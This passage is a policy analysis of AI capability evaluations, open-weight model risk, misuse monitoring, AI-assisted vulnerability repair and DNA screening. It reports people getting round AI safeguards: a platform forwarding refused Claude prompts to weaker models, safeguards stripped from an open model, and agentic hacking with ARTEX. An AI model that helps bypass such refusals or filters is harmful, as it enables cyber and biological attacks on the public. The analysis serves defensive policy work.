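missed = 1 − q × s

If evaluators test half of the models and a test catches a crossing 70% of the time, they miss 1 − 0.5 × 0.7 = 65% of crossings. With perfect tests they would still miss 50%, because half of the models are untested. If they gave every model the 70% test, they would miss only 30%, so in this example wider coverage helps more than better tests.

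These numbers are invented, and the formula assumes that evaluators pick models at random. If evaluators start with the most capable models, they will catch more of the crossings than calculated here.

A fuller calculation follows evaluators who keep testing as models improve. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, place danger on a scale from 0 to 10, with the threshold at 5 in their main example. Evaluators take the highest level at which any test has detected danger as their estimate of how dangerous the models are. They miss the crossing if every test between the threshold and the models' true level fails to detect anything. When the tests are equally sensitive at every level, the chance of that is

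missed = e^(−r × x)

where r is the detection rate per unit of danger and x is how far past the threshold the models have gone. At a rate of 0.5, which reproduces the weaker of the paper's two sets of tests, evaluators still have about an 8% chance of having noticed nothing when models reach level 10. Their estimate also runs about 2 units below the truth on average.

The result gets much worse if evaluators lack good tests for the highest levels of danger. Suppose the rate falls from 0.5 to 0.1 above level 6. The exponent is then 0.5 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 0.9, and the chance of missing the crossing rises to 41%. The paper compares these weaker tests with tests that are four times as sensitive:

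| Where the tests are sensitive | Chance of missing the crossing, stronger tests | Chance of missing it, weaker tests |
|---|---|---|
| At every level | close to 0 | just under 10% |
| Only up to slightly above the threshold | about 10% | about 40% |
| Only below the threshold | over 80% | over 80% |

These figures look better than 65% mainly because evaluators who miss the first model past the threshold can still catch a later, more dangerous one. For a model only 1 unit past the threshold, the weaker tests have a 61% chance of missing the crossing, which is close to the simple estimate.

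For open weights, the first model matters most, because its developer can't withdraw it when evaluators find the danger in a later one.

Bova and colleagues call their numbers purely illustrative. They assume that danger can be measured on a single scale and that tests never raise false alarms. When they considered applying the method to real evaluations, they found it hard to infer how sensitive those tests were. So nobody can yet use the formula to say how many threshold crossings evaluators are missing.

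The paper also describes how a company working to a deadline may dismiss an early sign of danger as a false alarm, then spend its effort justifying the dismissal. Nobody would then act on the danger, even though the test had detected it.

Testing can continue after release, and UK AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* lists widespread testing by outsiders as a benefit of openness. Outsiders also don't face the developer's release deadline. But Bova and colleagues point out that evaluators have to prepare for the next model at the same time, and they doubt that later testing would correct an underestimate quickly unless a surprising, concrete hazard drew attention to it.

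Outsiders can test models, as the nonprofit Tech Against Terrorism did with 27 chatbots, using almost 2,400 prompts based on real terrorism cases. The worst performer was an open-weight model that answered every prompt after someone had removed its safeguards, according to LBC's *AI chatbots pose 'national security threat', warns expert*. The nonprofit could publish that result but could not take the model out of circulation.

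### Acceptance as a policy

A government that adopts this policy accepts that tests will miss some dangerous models, and it pays for ways to notice harm early, find out who caused it and limit the damage. A government that neither tests models nor prepares for harm has accepted the same risk through neglect.

Hospitals and companies need to report attacks to a central body, including any sign that the attacker used AI. Investigators need the skills to identify the attacker and, if possible, the model, as well as legal powers to get records from companies that host models. An incident report that lists the wrong model, or none, may still help other potential targets protect themselves, but regulators can't use it to identify which model has become dangerous.

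Emergency plans would settle in advance who acts when someone discovers late that a model has crossed the threshold. One option is to make hosting companies filter requests to the model. *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models*, by the British defense think tank RUSI, looked at five prominent hosting companies and found that none publicly documented a mandatory safety filter on every request and answer. Suitable filters already exist, so a government could agree with these companies beforehand on how to switch them on. Attackers could move to a foreign host or run the model themselves, but running it themselves is expensive. RUSI estimates that the hardware for a leading open-weight model from July 2026 costs £220,000 to £260,000 to buy, or £31,000 to £34,000 a month to rent.

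Because the attacker may be abroad, unknown or unable to pay, a liability law could let victims sue a developer or hosting company that failed to take reasonable precautions. That would give developers a reason to test even where no regulator requires it. Such a law would work badly for the largest harms, because the damage could exceed everything the company owns. It would also do little about a hobbyist who retrained the model and published the result under a false name.

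The US agency NTIA defended a cautious form of this policy in 2024. According to the Benton Institute's summary, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, NTIA advised the government to build new capacity to monitor risks but not to restrict open weights immediately. NTIA wanted to collect evidence partly through audits and disclosures, which would be compulsory if appropriate. It was therefore still trying to detect dangerous abilities rather than accepting that it would miss them. NTIA's *Policy Approaches* adds that monitoring would need technical, social, legal and economic expertise, and that researchers would have to develop many of the methods.

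Uren goes further on hacking, where he thinks it is too late to keep the ability from attackers. The law firm Mishcon de Reya takes a middle position in *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026). It expects sophisticated attackers to get advanced capabilities despite restrictions, so it thinks institutions have to adapt, but it still wants regulation based on a model's capability and risk.

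None of this justifies waiting for a catastrophe to reveal a dangerous model. NTIA's advice was provisional, and Uren was writing about hacking. Even Kapoor and Narayanan, who expect dangerous models to spread, want governments to screen DNA orders more strictly before an attack.

### What closed developers can see

Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for using Claude in malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations the company disrupted from December 2025 to August 2026, including biological misuse.

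Anthropic described five cases in which people used Claude in ways that could have supported the development of biological weapons. The users were working scientists, and Anthropic said it could not assert that they intended harm, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*. The company banned their accounts and used what it learned to improve its safeguards. It also reviewed 30 days of activity and found about 35 separate research efforts that might be concerning, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*.

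In May 2026, a safety filter blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that would have made the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade the immune system. *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research* (Singh, 2026) reports that the company's investigation found links between the work and a military research institute, although the application called the researchers civilians. The request had come through another company's AI platform, which was bypassing Anthropic's regional restrictions and automatically sent prompts that Claude refused to other models with weaker safeguards.

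Anthropic could see the refused prompt but could not control how the next model responded to it. If that was an open-weight model on a private server, no developer would have seen the response.

Monitoring has limits even for a closed model. Anthropic banned the accounts and helped take down the relay networks, but the operator later returned under new identities. In another case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning work on bird flu. Anthropic's filters blocked the researcher from its more capable models, and the researcher used weaker ones instead. The company has a commercial interest in showing that closed models allow useful oversight, and its report can include only the misuse it caught.

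Still, investigators can't easily get this evidence elsewhere. Anthropic found people at the planning stage, before anyone had been hurt. The users who went to such trouble to reach Claude may have done so because it was better than the open alternatives. If open models matched it with no delay, people with something to hide would have less reason to keep using a model that a company could monitor.

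### What investigators can see after an open release

For open weights, the evidence usually comes from victims and from attackers' mistakes. In the best recent example, the security company CrowdStrike reported on October 29, 2026 that a China-linked group it calls VAPOR PANDA had attacked more than 200 organizations in at least 14 countries within 11 days, mainly using a DeepSeek model. The targets included 19 US organizations in fields such as defense, nuclear energy and finance, according to National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed*.

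The group used ARTEX, a free program that gives a language model hacking tools and divides a break-in among several AI agents. A person directed the agents in Chinese. According to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026), CrowdStrike traced the activity to a single control server and recovered transcripts of the instructions. In one transcript, the operator told the agents to look for Windows machines that weren't running CrowdStrike's security software.

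Investigators can learn a lot about an attack that uses an open-weight model. The speed of such attacks may even make them easier to spot. A CrowdStrike executive said that hackers working by hand typically entered up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX could exceed 1,500.

The harm was harder to measure. CrowdStrike told the news site CyberScoop that the attackers had probably broken into about 140 targets, but it had only moderate confidence in some of those cases. There were only nine organizations where it had confirmed what the attackers did once inside. CrowdStrike also couldn't identify a second model the group had used, according to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*. ARTEX can work with models from many companies, so an attacker can change models without changing much else.

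Google's investigators began seeing ARTEX in their cases in late August, about two months before CrowdStrike published its report. ARTEX's developer withdrew the program in October because of the misuse, but copies still circulate. Several large security companies were looking, but the public warning still came after many of the attacks.

Inferring a model's ability from an attack is also difficult. A person directed the DeepSeek model, and a program supplied its tools. CrowdStrike's findings show that this combination was dangerous, but an evaluator would still have to test the model to learn how much it contributed. If the hackers used DeepSeek's own service, the company could in principle have monitored and banned them, as Anthropic does. But the developer of an open-weight model can do this only to users who choose its service.

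Other researchers have had the same trouble with attribution. TeamT5, a Taiwanese security company, found that Chinese state-affiliated groups more than doubled their attacks after they began giving routine work to AI, but it couldn't always tell which model they had used, as NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say* reports. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs a public incident monitor that has an entry on these attacks, *Chinese Hackers Double Cyberattacks Using DeepSeek AI* (2026). An AI system wrote the entry from a news article that also mentioned Claude Code and ChatGPT. The monitor makes known incidents easier to find, but it can't discover an attack that no victim or researcher has reported.

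RUSI notes that most documented criminal use of AI so far has involved closed models. This is weak evidence that criminals prefer them, because developers of closed models search their records and publish what they find, and nobody does the same for models on private servers.

RUSI therefore wants the British government to clarify how its investigatory powers apply to open-weight models before criminals use them routinely. How those powers apply may depend on where the model runs. A hosting company may have payment details and logs that investigators can demand, but if a criminal runs the model on his own machine, there may be no company to ask, and the police may have to find the machine first. RUSI also wants police, policymakers and researchers to build the necessary relationships and skills now. Britain has begun to add some capacity. MI5, its domestic security service, opened an AI threat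 center in October, according to Constantin (2026), in *MI5 opens an AI threat centre*.

### When society can learn from incidents

Watching for harm works best when early harms are small and frequent. Suppose a government needs to see n incidents before it responds properly, and each incident has an independent chance p of being a catastrophe. The chance of learning the lesson without suffering a catastrophe is

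(1 − p)ⁿ

If the government needs 20 incidents to learn how to respond, and each has a 0.1% chance of being catastrophic, it has a 98% chance of learning before a catastrophe. If each has a 20% chance, the government has only a 51% chance of getting through three without a catastrophe. Even a government that responds perfectly after a single incident runs the risk that the first one is catastrophic.

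Much ordinary hacking resembles the first case. CrowdStrike counted about 45 attacks by AI agents in September 2026 and had counted 126 for October when it reported. Defenders can study these attacks, look for the same traces on other networks and fix the flaws that were exploited. Some organizations will suffer badly while others learn from them, but most can recover.

A long run of small attacks doesn't rule out a large one. An attacker may spend months inside a power company's network without doing visible damage. Incident statistics would look reassuring during that time, and the first harm anyone noticed could be a national blackout. Under a policy of acceptance, those statistics should therefore include discovered intrusions as well as completed attacks.

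Biology is closer to the second case, because the first successful attack could kill a very large number of people. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said in November that models' cyber ability, "and soon the bio ability", would become high enough to do real harm, according to Ding and Anderson. Experience of responding to AI-assisted hacking incidents would be a poor guide to handling biology, because it would come from harms that people could survive and study. A government that had coped with hacking this way might still be tempted to rely on it.

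For catastrophic harms, investigators have to learn from attempts that fail or are stopped early. Anthropic's 35 research efforts are useful for this reason, even if most turn out to be legitimate. Many such attempts are hard to see when people use open-weight models, so governments would need to look for signs outside the model. For example, a company that makes synthetic DNA can report a suspicious order whichever model the customer used.

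## Whether software can be secured before open models catch up

Software security was the first field in which defenders had a real chance to use the lag. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and offered it only to selected organizations. On August 28, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, which Anthropic considers comparable. Organizations that had Mythos Preview from the first day had 143 days to repair their software before anyone could download a similar model, but they found flaws much faster than they could fix them.

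### Who got early access

Anthropic's program, Project Glasswing, began with 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. They shared up to $100 million in free usage, after which they would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (Anthropic, *Project Glasswing*, 2026). Anthropic also gave $4 million to open-source security organizations.

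The first results included a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg. Automated tests had run the faulty line in FFmpeg five million times without catching it. The developers had fixed both flaws by the time Anthropic announced the program.

On June 2, Anthropic invited about 150 more organizations from over 15 countries. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the first group had included few organizations from power, water and healthcare. The new members had to meet security requirements before getting access, so they had at most 87 days of access before GLM-5.3 came out. NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, also got access, according to a Financial Times report cited in Techzine's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 200 organizations*.

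Other security teams waited longer for access. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reported that Anthropic merged Glasswing into a program with three levels of access on October 6. The lowest level lets security teams and open-source maintainers apply to use a Mythos model for defensive work. By October 6, attackers had been able to download GLM-5.3 for more than five weeks.

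OpenAI's program, Daybreak, also gives approved users models with looser cyber safeguards, but there is much less evidence of what it has fixed. Its clearest result is the set of Firefox flaws that GPT-6 Cyber found, which OpenAI announced only in November, after the open-weight models had arrived. By then, judging by the Vals simulations, approved defenders had only a small advantage over anyone who downloaded DeepSeek's model.

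### What they found and how much they fixed

Glasswing's partners verified at least 129,000 flaws between April and July, CNA reports, and Anthropic's own scans of open-source software found about 5,500 more by October. More than 33,000 of the combined total were rated high or critical in severity. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* adds that developers had released just over 9,300 patches, and that the partners' figures came from only 33 organizations. Anthropic thinks the true number of flaws is at least five times higher.

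If each patch fixed one flaw, developers had fixed about 7% of the flaws they knew about. Even if every patch had fixed a serious flaw, they would have fixed only 28% of the serious ones.

The record for open-source software is more detailed. Anthropic's progress report from May, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), gives early figures, and Anthropic (2026) keeps a running count in its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*:

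| What the count covers | Flaws | Fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to open-source maintainers by May 22 | 530 | 75 |
| All flaws that Anthropic had reported to open-source maintainers by November 2 | 5,087 | 629 |
| Flaws that 33 partners and Anthropic had found by the October announcement | about 135,000 | over 9,300 |

The share of reported flaws with a fix was no higher in November than in May, when Anthropic could reasonably say that it was too early to expect many fixes. It had promised maintainers 90 days before it would publish a flaw, and in May much of that time remained.

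The delays begin before a maintainer hears about a flaw. By November, Anthropic's models had found 37,966 suspected flaws, and outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94%. Most of the rest are probably real too, but someone still has to reproduce each one, judge how serious it is and write a report. Then the maintainer, often a volunteer, has to design a fix. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

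Companies that repair their own code don't have to coordinate with outsiders. Customers of Anthropic's Claude Security fixed more than 2,100 flaws in the product's first three weeks, using Claude Opus 4.7, which is less capable than Mythos Preview.

Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck thinks Glasswing's results are much worse than Anthropic's totals suggest. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger, with only 15 added between September and November. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) repeats the figure of 217. That figure is probably too low, because Garrity traced 442 published vulnerability records to Anthropic, and the dashboard's count of fixes rose from 421 to 629 between September and November. But Garrity is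 right that Anthropic's records disagree with each other, which makes its progress hard to check.

Garrity's (2026) comparison of severity ratings is more damaging. In September, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* compared ratings for flaws that both Claude and the software's maintainers had assessed. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that high. An organization that relied on Claude's ratings would have trouble deciding what to fix first.

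### Firefox

Mozilla has published the most detailed account of what early access achieved. The work started before Glasswing, with a model that anyone could pay to use. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them high-severity, almost a fifth of the number of high-severity vulnerabilities it fixed in all of 2025.

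Opus 4.6 was much worse at exploiting flaws than at finding them. In several hundred attempts, it turned a flaw into a working exploit only twice, and only after the researchers had removed some of the browser's protections. In March, a month before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the researchers concluded that defenders had the advantage but probably wouldn't keep it for long.

Firefox 150, released that April, fixed 271 vulnerabilities that an early version of Mythos Preview had found, according to Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* lists 180 of these as high-severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low, and gives a total of 423 security fixes for the month. Outsiders reported 41 of the other flaws, and Mozilla found the remaining 111 itself, about a third of them with Mythos Preview.

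CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* compares the 423 fixes with roughly 420 in the previous 14 months. Mozilla's own chart is consistent with that total. It shows 20 to 30 fixes a month in 2025 and 60 to 70 a month in February and March 2026, or roughly 360 to 500 over the 14 months.

The new model accounts for only part of the increase. Between February and April, Mozilla also improved a system it had built that uses AI models to search the code and test whether each suspected flaw is real. More than 100 people contributed code to the effort, and Mozilla describes long days over several months. Few software makers could assign that many people to security at short notice.

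A high-severity rating also doesn't mean an attacker could have taken over someone's computer with the flaw alone. Firefox has several layers of protection, and attackers generally have to combine flaws to get through them. One of Mozilla's earlier design changes blocked a whole type of attack, and Mozilla's logs show that Mythos Preview repeatedly tried attacks of that type and failed. This kind of protection works even against flaws nobody has found yet.

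Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, concluded, "Defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively" (quoted in Willison, 2026). He argued that the number of flaws is finite and that Mythos Preview had found none that an elite human researcher couldn't have found. If AI makes every such flaw easy to find, attackers can no longer benefit from spending months looking for one that defenders missed.

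But Mozilla hadn't found all the flaws, and GPT-6 Cyber and Mythos 5.2 were still finding more seven months later. Some of these may be in new code, but others were probably there in April, so "secure" meant only that the best model at the time had found little more.

### The four steps of a repair

For a software fix, the response time R has four parts:

R = time to find the flaw + time to write the fix + time to ship it + time to install it

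AI has shortened them very unevenly:

| Step | Recent evidence | Effect of AI so far |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Opus 4.6 reported its first new Firefox flaw after 20 minutes | Very large |
| Write | Two weeks on average for serious flaws that Mythos Preview found | Some help, but people still review the work |
| Ship | A median of 19 days for a set of Firefox fixes | Only where developers changed their schedules |
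| Install | 7 days to reach 90% of devices through a fast Windows service, and often weeks or months elsewhere | Little |

The two-week average for writing a fix comes from Anthropic's May report. At that time, maintainers had fixed only 75 of 530 serious flaws. If the average covers only finished fixes, the typical flaw takes longer to fix. AI models can draft a fix, and many Glasswing partners use Mythos Preview for this, but a developer still has to check that the fix removes the flaw without breaking something else.

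The figures for shipping and installing come from an Anthropic study, *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026). Firefox is close to the best case, because it downloads updates automatically and users only have to restart it. Windows Autopatch, which manages updates for organizations, is also fast, but it doesn't force a restart until day 11.

Medical devices and industrial control systems take much longer to update. Their owners may have to wait for scheduled maintenance or for the manufacturer, or may have promised customers not to interrupt service. Xiao and colleagues give no measured delay for this equipment. A small clinic or business may not employ anyone to install updates.

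Suppose a hospital scanner's manufacturer releases software every three months and its technician visits every six months. If a fix for a security flaw takes two weeks to write and just misses both a release and a visit, the hospital could wait 14 + 90 + 180 = 284 days for it. That is about twice the 143 days between Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3. Using a model to find the flaw instantly would save almost none of that time.

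Past attacks have succeeded because people were slow to install fixes. WannaCry, the 2017 worm that disrupted hospitals in England, struck 59 days after Microsoft released the fix. When Z.ai published the smaller GLM-5.3 Flash, the blogger jyn warned in *a year to fix security* that Glasswing and Daybreak were running out of time, and said the hard part that remained was deploying the fixes.

### When a fix exposes the flaw

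A software fix can put people at risk until they install it, because it shows attackers where the flaw was. This used to matter less because attackers needed scarce experts and usually weeks of work to exploit the flaw. In 2020, the security company Mandiant found that 16 of 25 such flaws had taken a month or more to exploit.

To test how much AI speeds up exploit writing, Xiao and colleagues gave Claude models 18 recent Firefox fixes and asked for working exploits of the flaws those fixes addressed. Mythos Preview produced its first exploit in just under an hour and eight in total in about 12 hours. Opus 4.8, the best public Claude model in the test, produced two with its safeguards off.

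Mozilla published the fix for the first of those flaws 18 days before it released the repaired version of Firefox. An attacker with Mythos Preview could therefore have had an exploit ready before users had an update to install.

Mythos Preview was tested on 21 fixes for the core of Windows and built eight exploits that gave an ordinary user complete control of the machine. The exploits cost about $2,000 each, and no other model produced any. Microsoft had rated exploitation as less likely or unlikely for 14 of the 21 flaws, but Mythos Preview could trigger 13 of those and fully exploit one. Ratings based on what human attackers can do may be a poor guide to which fixes to install first.

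These were laboratory results. The Firefox test used only the browser's JavaScript engine, without the outer protections that a real attack would have to defeat. Attackers also have to find victims, reach them and avoid detection, all of which takes time.

In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped into working one-click exploits for six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each. When Anthropic published similar results in June, only Mythos Preview could do this often. Less than five months later, anyone with suitable hardware and some money could attempt it with GLM-5.3.

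Developers can respond by shipping faster. Mozilla has moved its small updates from about once a month to about once a week. If an exploit takes one day to develop and a fix takes 19 days to ship, users are exposed for 18 days before they can install the fix. Shipping every fix in the next weekly update would cut that to at most 6 days. Developers still need time to test each update, since a bad one can break the software for everyone.

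Waiting to report a flaw is also getting riskier, because different models increasingly find the same flaws. From January 2027, Anthropic will publish serious flaws 30 days after reporting them instead of 90, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026). Anthropic argues that a finder's silence no longer keeps a flaw secret for months. The new deadline gives maintainers a reason to hurry, but some serious reports have already stayed open past the 90-day limit. Anthropic will also agree on longer schedules with vendors of critical infrastructure and other software that is hard to update, so fixes for much of the slowest software will remain slow.

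Because attackers can learn about flaws from published fixes, a backlog of old flaws is much safer to clear during the lag than after it. While only selected defenders had a model like Mythos Preview, Mozilla could publish hundreds of fixes and most users could install them before attackers had an easy way to exploit the flaws. Once an equally capable model is free to download, attackers can use it to try to exploit the flaws in each batch before users install the fixes.

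### Whether Mythos was overstated

If Mythos Preview was less special than Anthropic claimed, early access to it was less valuable. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier called Glasswing "a fantastic PR move" and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. Other skeptics pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about as well on several cyber tests, and that its release hadn't caused a disaster.

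Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) concluded from public evidence that Mythos Preview was clearly a large advance in writing exploits, about seven months ahead of the trend (90% interval 3 to 13 months). GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. Some comparisons had missed the difference between the two models because they used an earlier version of Mythos Preview or tests on which both models scored close to the maximum.

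Epoch thinks the size of the advance in finding flaws is unclear. Among 21 notable organizations, recorded serious vulnerabilities were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. The increase could reflect a better model, but the organizations were also spending much more on the search, partly with free credits from Anthropic and further money from Daybreak. The security startup AISLE claims that even small open-weight models can recognize several of the flaws Anthropic showcased, though recognizing a flaw may be easier than finding it in a large program.

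The best evidence for the skeptics comes from curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data. Its maintainers had already searched it with several AI tools when Mythos Preview reported five supposed vulnerabilities. Only one was real, and its severity was low. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos Preview was more advanced than the earlier tools at finding problems. A later Anthropic service for scanning open-source code did little better. By VulnCheck's count, curl's maintainers had rejected 19 of the service's 34 published reports and confirmed six as low-severity, with nine not yet assessed.

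Mozilla's results fit either view. Mythos Preview found over ten times as many flaws as Opus 4.6 had, but Mozilla had a better search system by then. Mozilla also used an early version of Mythos Preview. If that was the version Epoch found to be very close to GPT-5.5 in cyber ability, defenders could have found many of the same flaws with GPT-5.5, which also came out in April.

Garrity adds that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 vulnerabilities he traced to Anthropic. He takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. But a successful repair program would also keep the number low, and some attacks take a long time to discover.

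Schneier may therefore be right that Mythos Preview wasn't much better at finding flaws, but restricting it could still have been useful because its larger advance was in the skill that attackers need most. The restriction kept that skill from most attackers, while defenders could do much of their searching with other models.

### How much the head start was worth

Defenders secured only a small part of the software they examined, measured by number of flaws. The 7% figure counts patches that developers released, and some users will not have installed them. The share of people who benefited is larger, because a few programs have very many users. One Firefox update reaches hundreds of millions of people, while a flaw in an obscure open-source project may affect almost nobody. But the software in hospital equipment and power systems, where an attack could do the most harm, is among the slowest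 to be updated.

Some of these repairs would have happened without early access. Mozilla was already fixing 60 to 70 flaws a month with the help of public models. At that rate, April's 423 fixes would have taken more than six months, longer than it took GLM-5.3 to arrive. That estimate overstates the delay, since Mozilla was still improving its system and would probably have sped up anyway. Other researchers would also have found some of the open-source flaws. Garrity found 18 flaws in Anthropic's ledger that developers had fixed before Anthropic reported them. VulnCheck notes that AISLE had found and fixed one in the encryption software OpenSSL well before Anthropic's report.

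The head start was also incomplete. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that in June, hackers on Russian-language forums were already discussing how easily they could get GLM-5.2 to help with hacking. GLM-5.2 was weaker than Mythos Preview, but ordinary hacking no longer required a frontier model.

Giving everyone Mythos Preview on the same day would have helped security teams that Anthropic left out, some of which waited until October, but it would have been worse for Mozilla and its users. Attackers could have searched Firefox for the same flaws while Mozilla was still fixing hundreds of them, and they would have needed only the few that worked together. They could also have exploited each flaw in the weeks after Mozilla wrote the fix but before it shipped.

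For most hospitals and small businesses, their suppliers' access mattered more than their own. Early access could have helped more of them if Anthropic had included the makers of medical and industrial equipment in April, because those companies need the most time.

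## Whether biological defenses can be ready in time

A software company can ship an urgent fix within weeks, but most defenses against a new disease take years to build. Because of this difference, Amodei doubts that wide access to AI favors defenders. In Anthropic's statement on open weights, he worries that capable models could help someone use widely available materials to quickly turn a pandemic virus into a weapon, while defense would be "a multi-year operational task in the best case". His example is Operation Warp Speed, the US program that paid for Covid-19 vaccines. The history of vaccines mostly supports his claim that defense is slow, but how much AI would speed up an attack is much less certain.

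### What vaccines have taken

Scientists in China published the genome of the Covid-19 virus on January 11, 2020, and the American company Moderna finished designing its vaccine two days later. On December 2, 326 days after the genome was published, Britain authorized the first vaccine to complete a large trial. Most of that time went into testing the vaccines and preparing to make them, so designing a vaccine faster would have saved very little time.

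Amodei's "multi-year" is right for the whole operation, though not for developing the vaccine. Warp Speed began in May 2020 and had an authorized vaccine in about seven months. Vaccinating people took longer. At the end of 2021, almost two years after scientists published the virus's genome, only about half of the world's people had completed a first course, and in the poorest countries fewer than one person in ten had received even one dose.

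Covid-19 was also a favorable case, because researchers had studied related viruses since the SARS outbreak of 2003 and knew which protein to target. Manufacturers had even more experience with influenza when a new strain appeared in April 2009, but most American doses still arrived after the autumn wave had peaked. There is still no vaccine against HIV after more than 40 years of work.

CEPI, an international fund for epidemic vaccines, wants to have a vaccine ready for authorization within 100 days of a pathogen being identified. Governments can prepare by funding prototype vaccines for whole families of viruses and keeping factories and trial sites ready. But developers can't begin the final vaccine when an AI evaluation finds that a model could help make a dangerous virus, because they still don't know which virus someone will make. For an unfamiliar pathogen, the 100 days would begin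 only after doctors had found it in patients, whether open-weight models lagged closed ones by four months or not at all.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Many laboratories order custom DNA from specialized companies, and screening these orders could stop some attacks before anyone falls ill. To screen an order, a company compares the requested sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins, checks the customer, and then fills, delays or refuses the order, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*.

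The US government first issued voluntary guidance on nucleic acid screening in 2010. According to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026), the Biden administration later made screening a condition of federal funding, but a 2025 executive order canceled that requirement. The order gave officials 90 days to revise the rules. Legis1 (2026) reported that in July 2026 the Congressional Research Service still couldn't determine whether they had done so.

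The new policy came out on November 5, 2026, 15 months late. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes its terms. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers. The suppliers must screen all but the shortest orders with software that NIST has verified, check who their customers are, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop synthesizers, which make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory, must run only jobs that verified screening software has authorized. Violators can lose federal funding for up to five years.

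The policy takes full effect in October 2027, 29 months after the order that called for it. The defense was comparatively easy to introduce because the technology existed and much of the industry wanted a rule. In June, leaders of American DNA manufacturers and the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking Congress to require screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

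Congress hasn't yet required every American supplier to screen, so a privately funded laboratory or an individual can still buy from a company that screens nothing. Bills are pending in both chambers, and NTI wants Congress to combine them early in its next term and give the Commerce Department a year to write the rules. Even on that schedule, binding rules for every American supplier would arrive around the beginning of 2028.

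The UK, the EU and New Zealand also have screening initiatives, which Hopkins (2026) examines in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*. The UK issued voluntary guidance in 2024, and the European Commission proposed binding rules in late 2025. ChinaTalk estimates that China has about 34% of the world's DNA synthesis providers. Many major companies screen voluntarily, but one that doesn't can undo much of the others' work. Hopkins suggests that foreign suppliers may adopt American standards to keep American customers, which is plausible for large exporters but not for a small company that sells locally.

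*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), drawing on an article in *Science*, reports that biosecurity experts welcomed the US policy but listed several ways around it. Kevin Esvelt of MIT worries that someone could divide an order among suppliers to stay under the minimum length. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that the policy doesn't cover the benchtop machines laboratories already own, and that people can alter DNA without synthesizing it from scratch.

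The 2030 goals of Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit that funds work on screening, suggest how much even a successful program might achieve. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian, 2026) sets targets of more than 80% of suppliers screening both orders and customers, and 90% recognizing dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If 80% of suppliers screen and 90% of those catch a particular dangerous order, a randomly chosen supplier stops it 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of the time. Someone who could try three suppliers without consequences would have a 1 − 0.72³ = 63% chance of getting the order filled. If every supplier that caught the order also reported it, the chance of getting it filled before anyone alerted the police would be only 28%. Reporting therefore matters as much as refusing, and Monrad and colleagues also want to keep attackers from learning which suppliers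 are lax.

Some gaps in screening can be closed quickly. In October 2025, researchers reported that AI-redesigned proteins could get past screening software in computer tests, and the companies behind the software had shipped fixes before the paper appeared, according to Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*. The researchers hadn't shown that the redesigned proteins would be dangerous. Other gaps will take longer to close. Monrad and colleagues write that screening gene-length orders is no longer enough by itself, because of new ways to assemble genomes from short pieces, and that AI agents may make many current screening procedures inadequate until someone patches them.

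### Noticing an outbreak and slowing it

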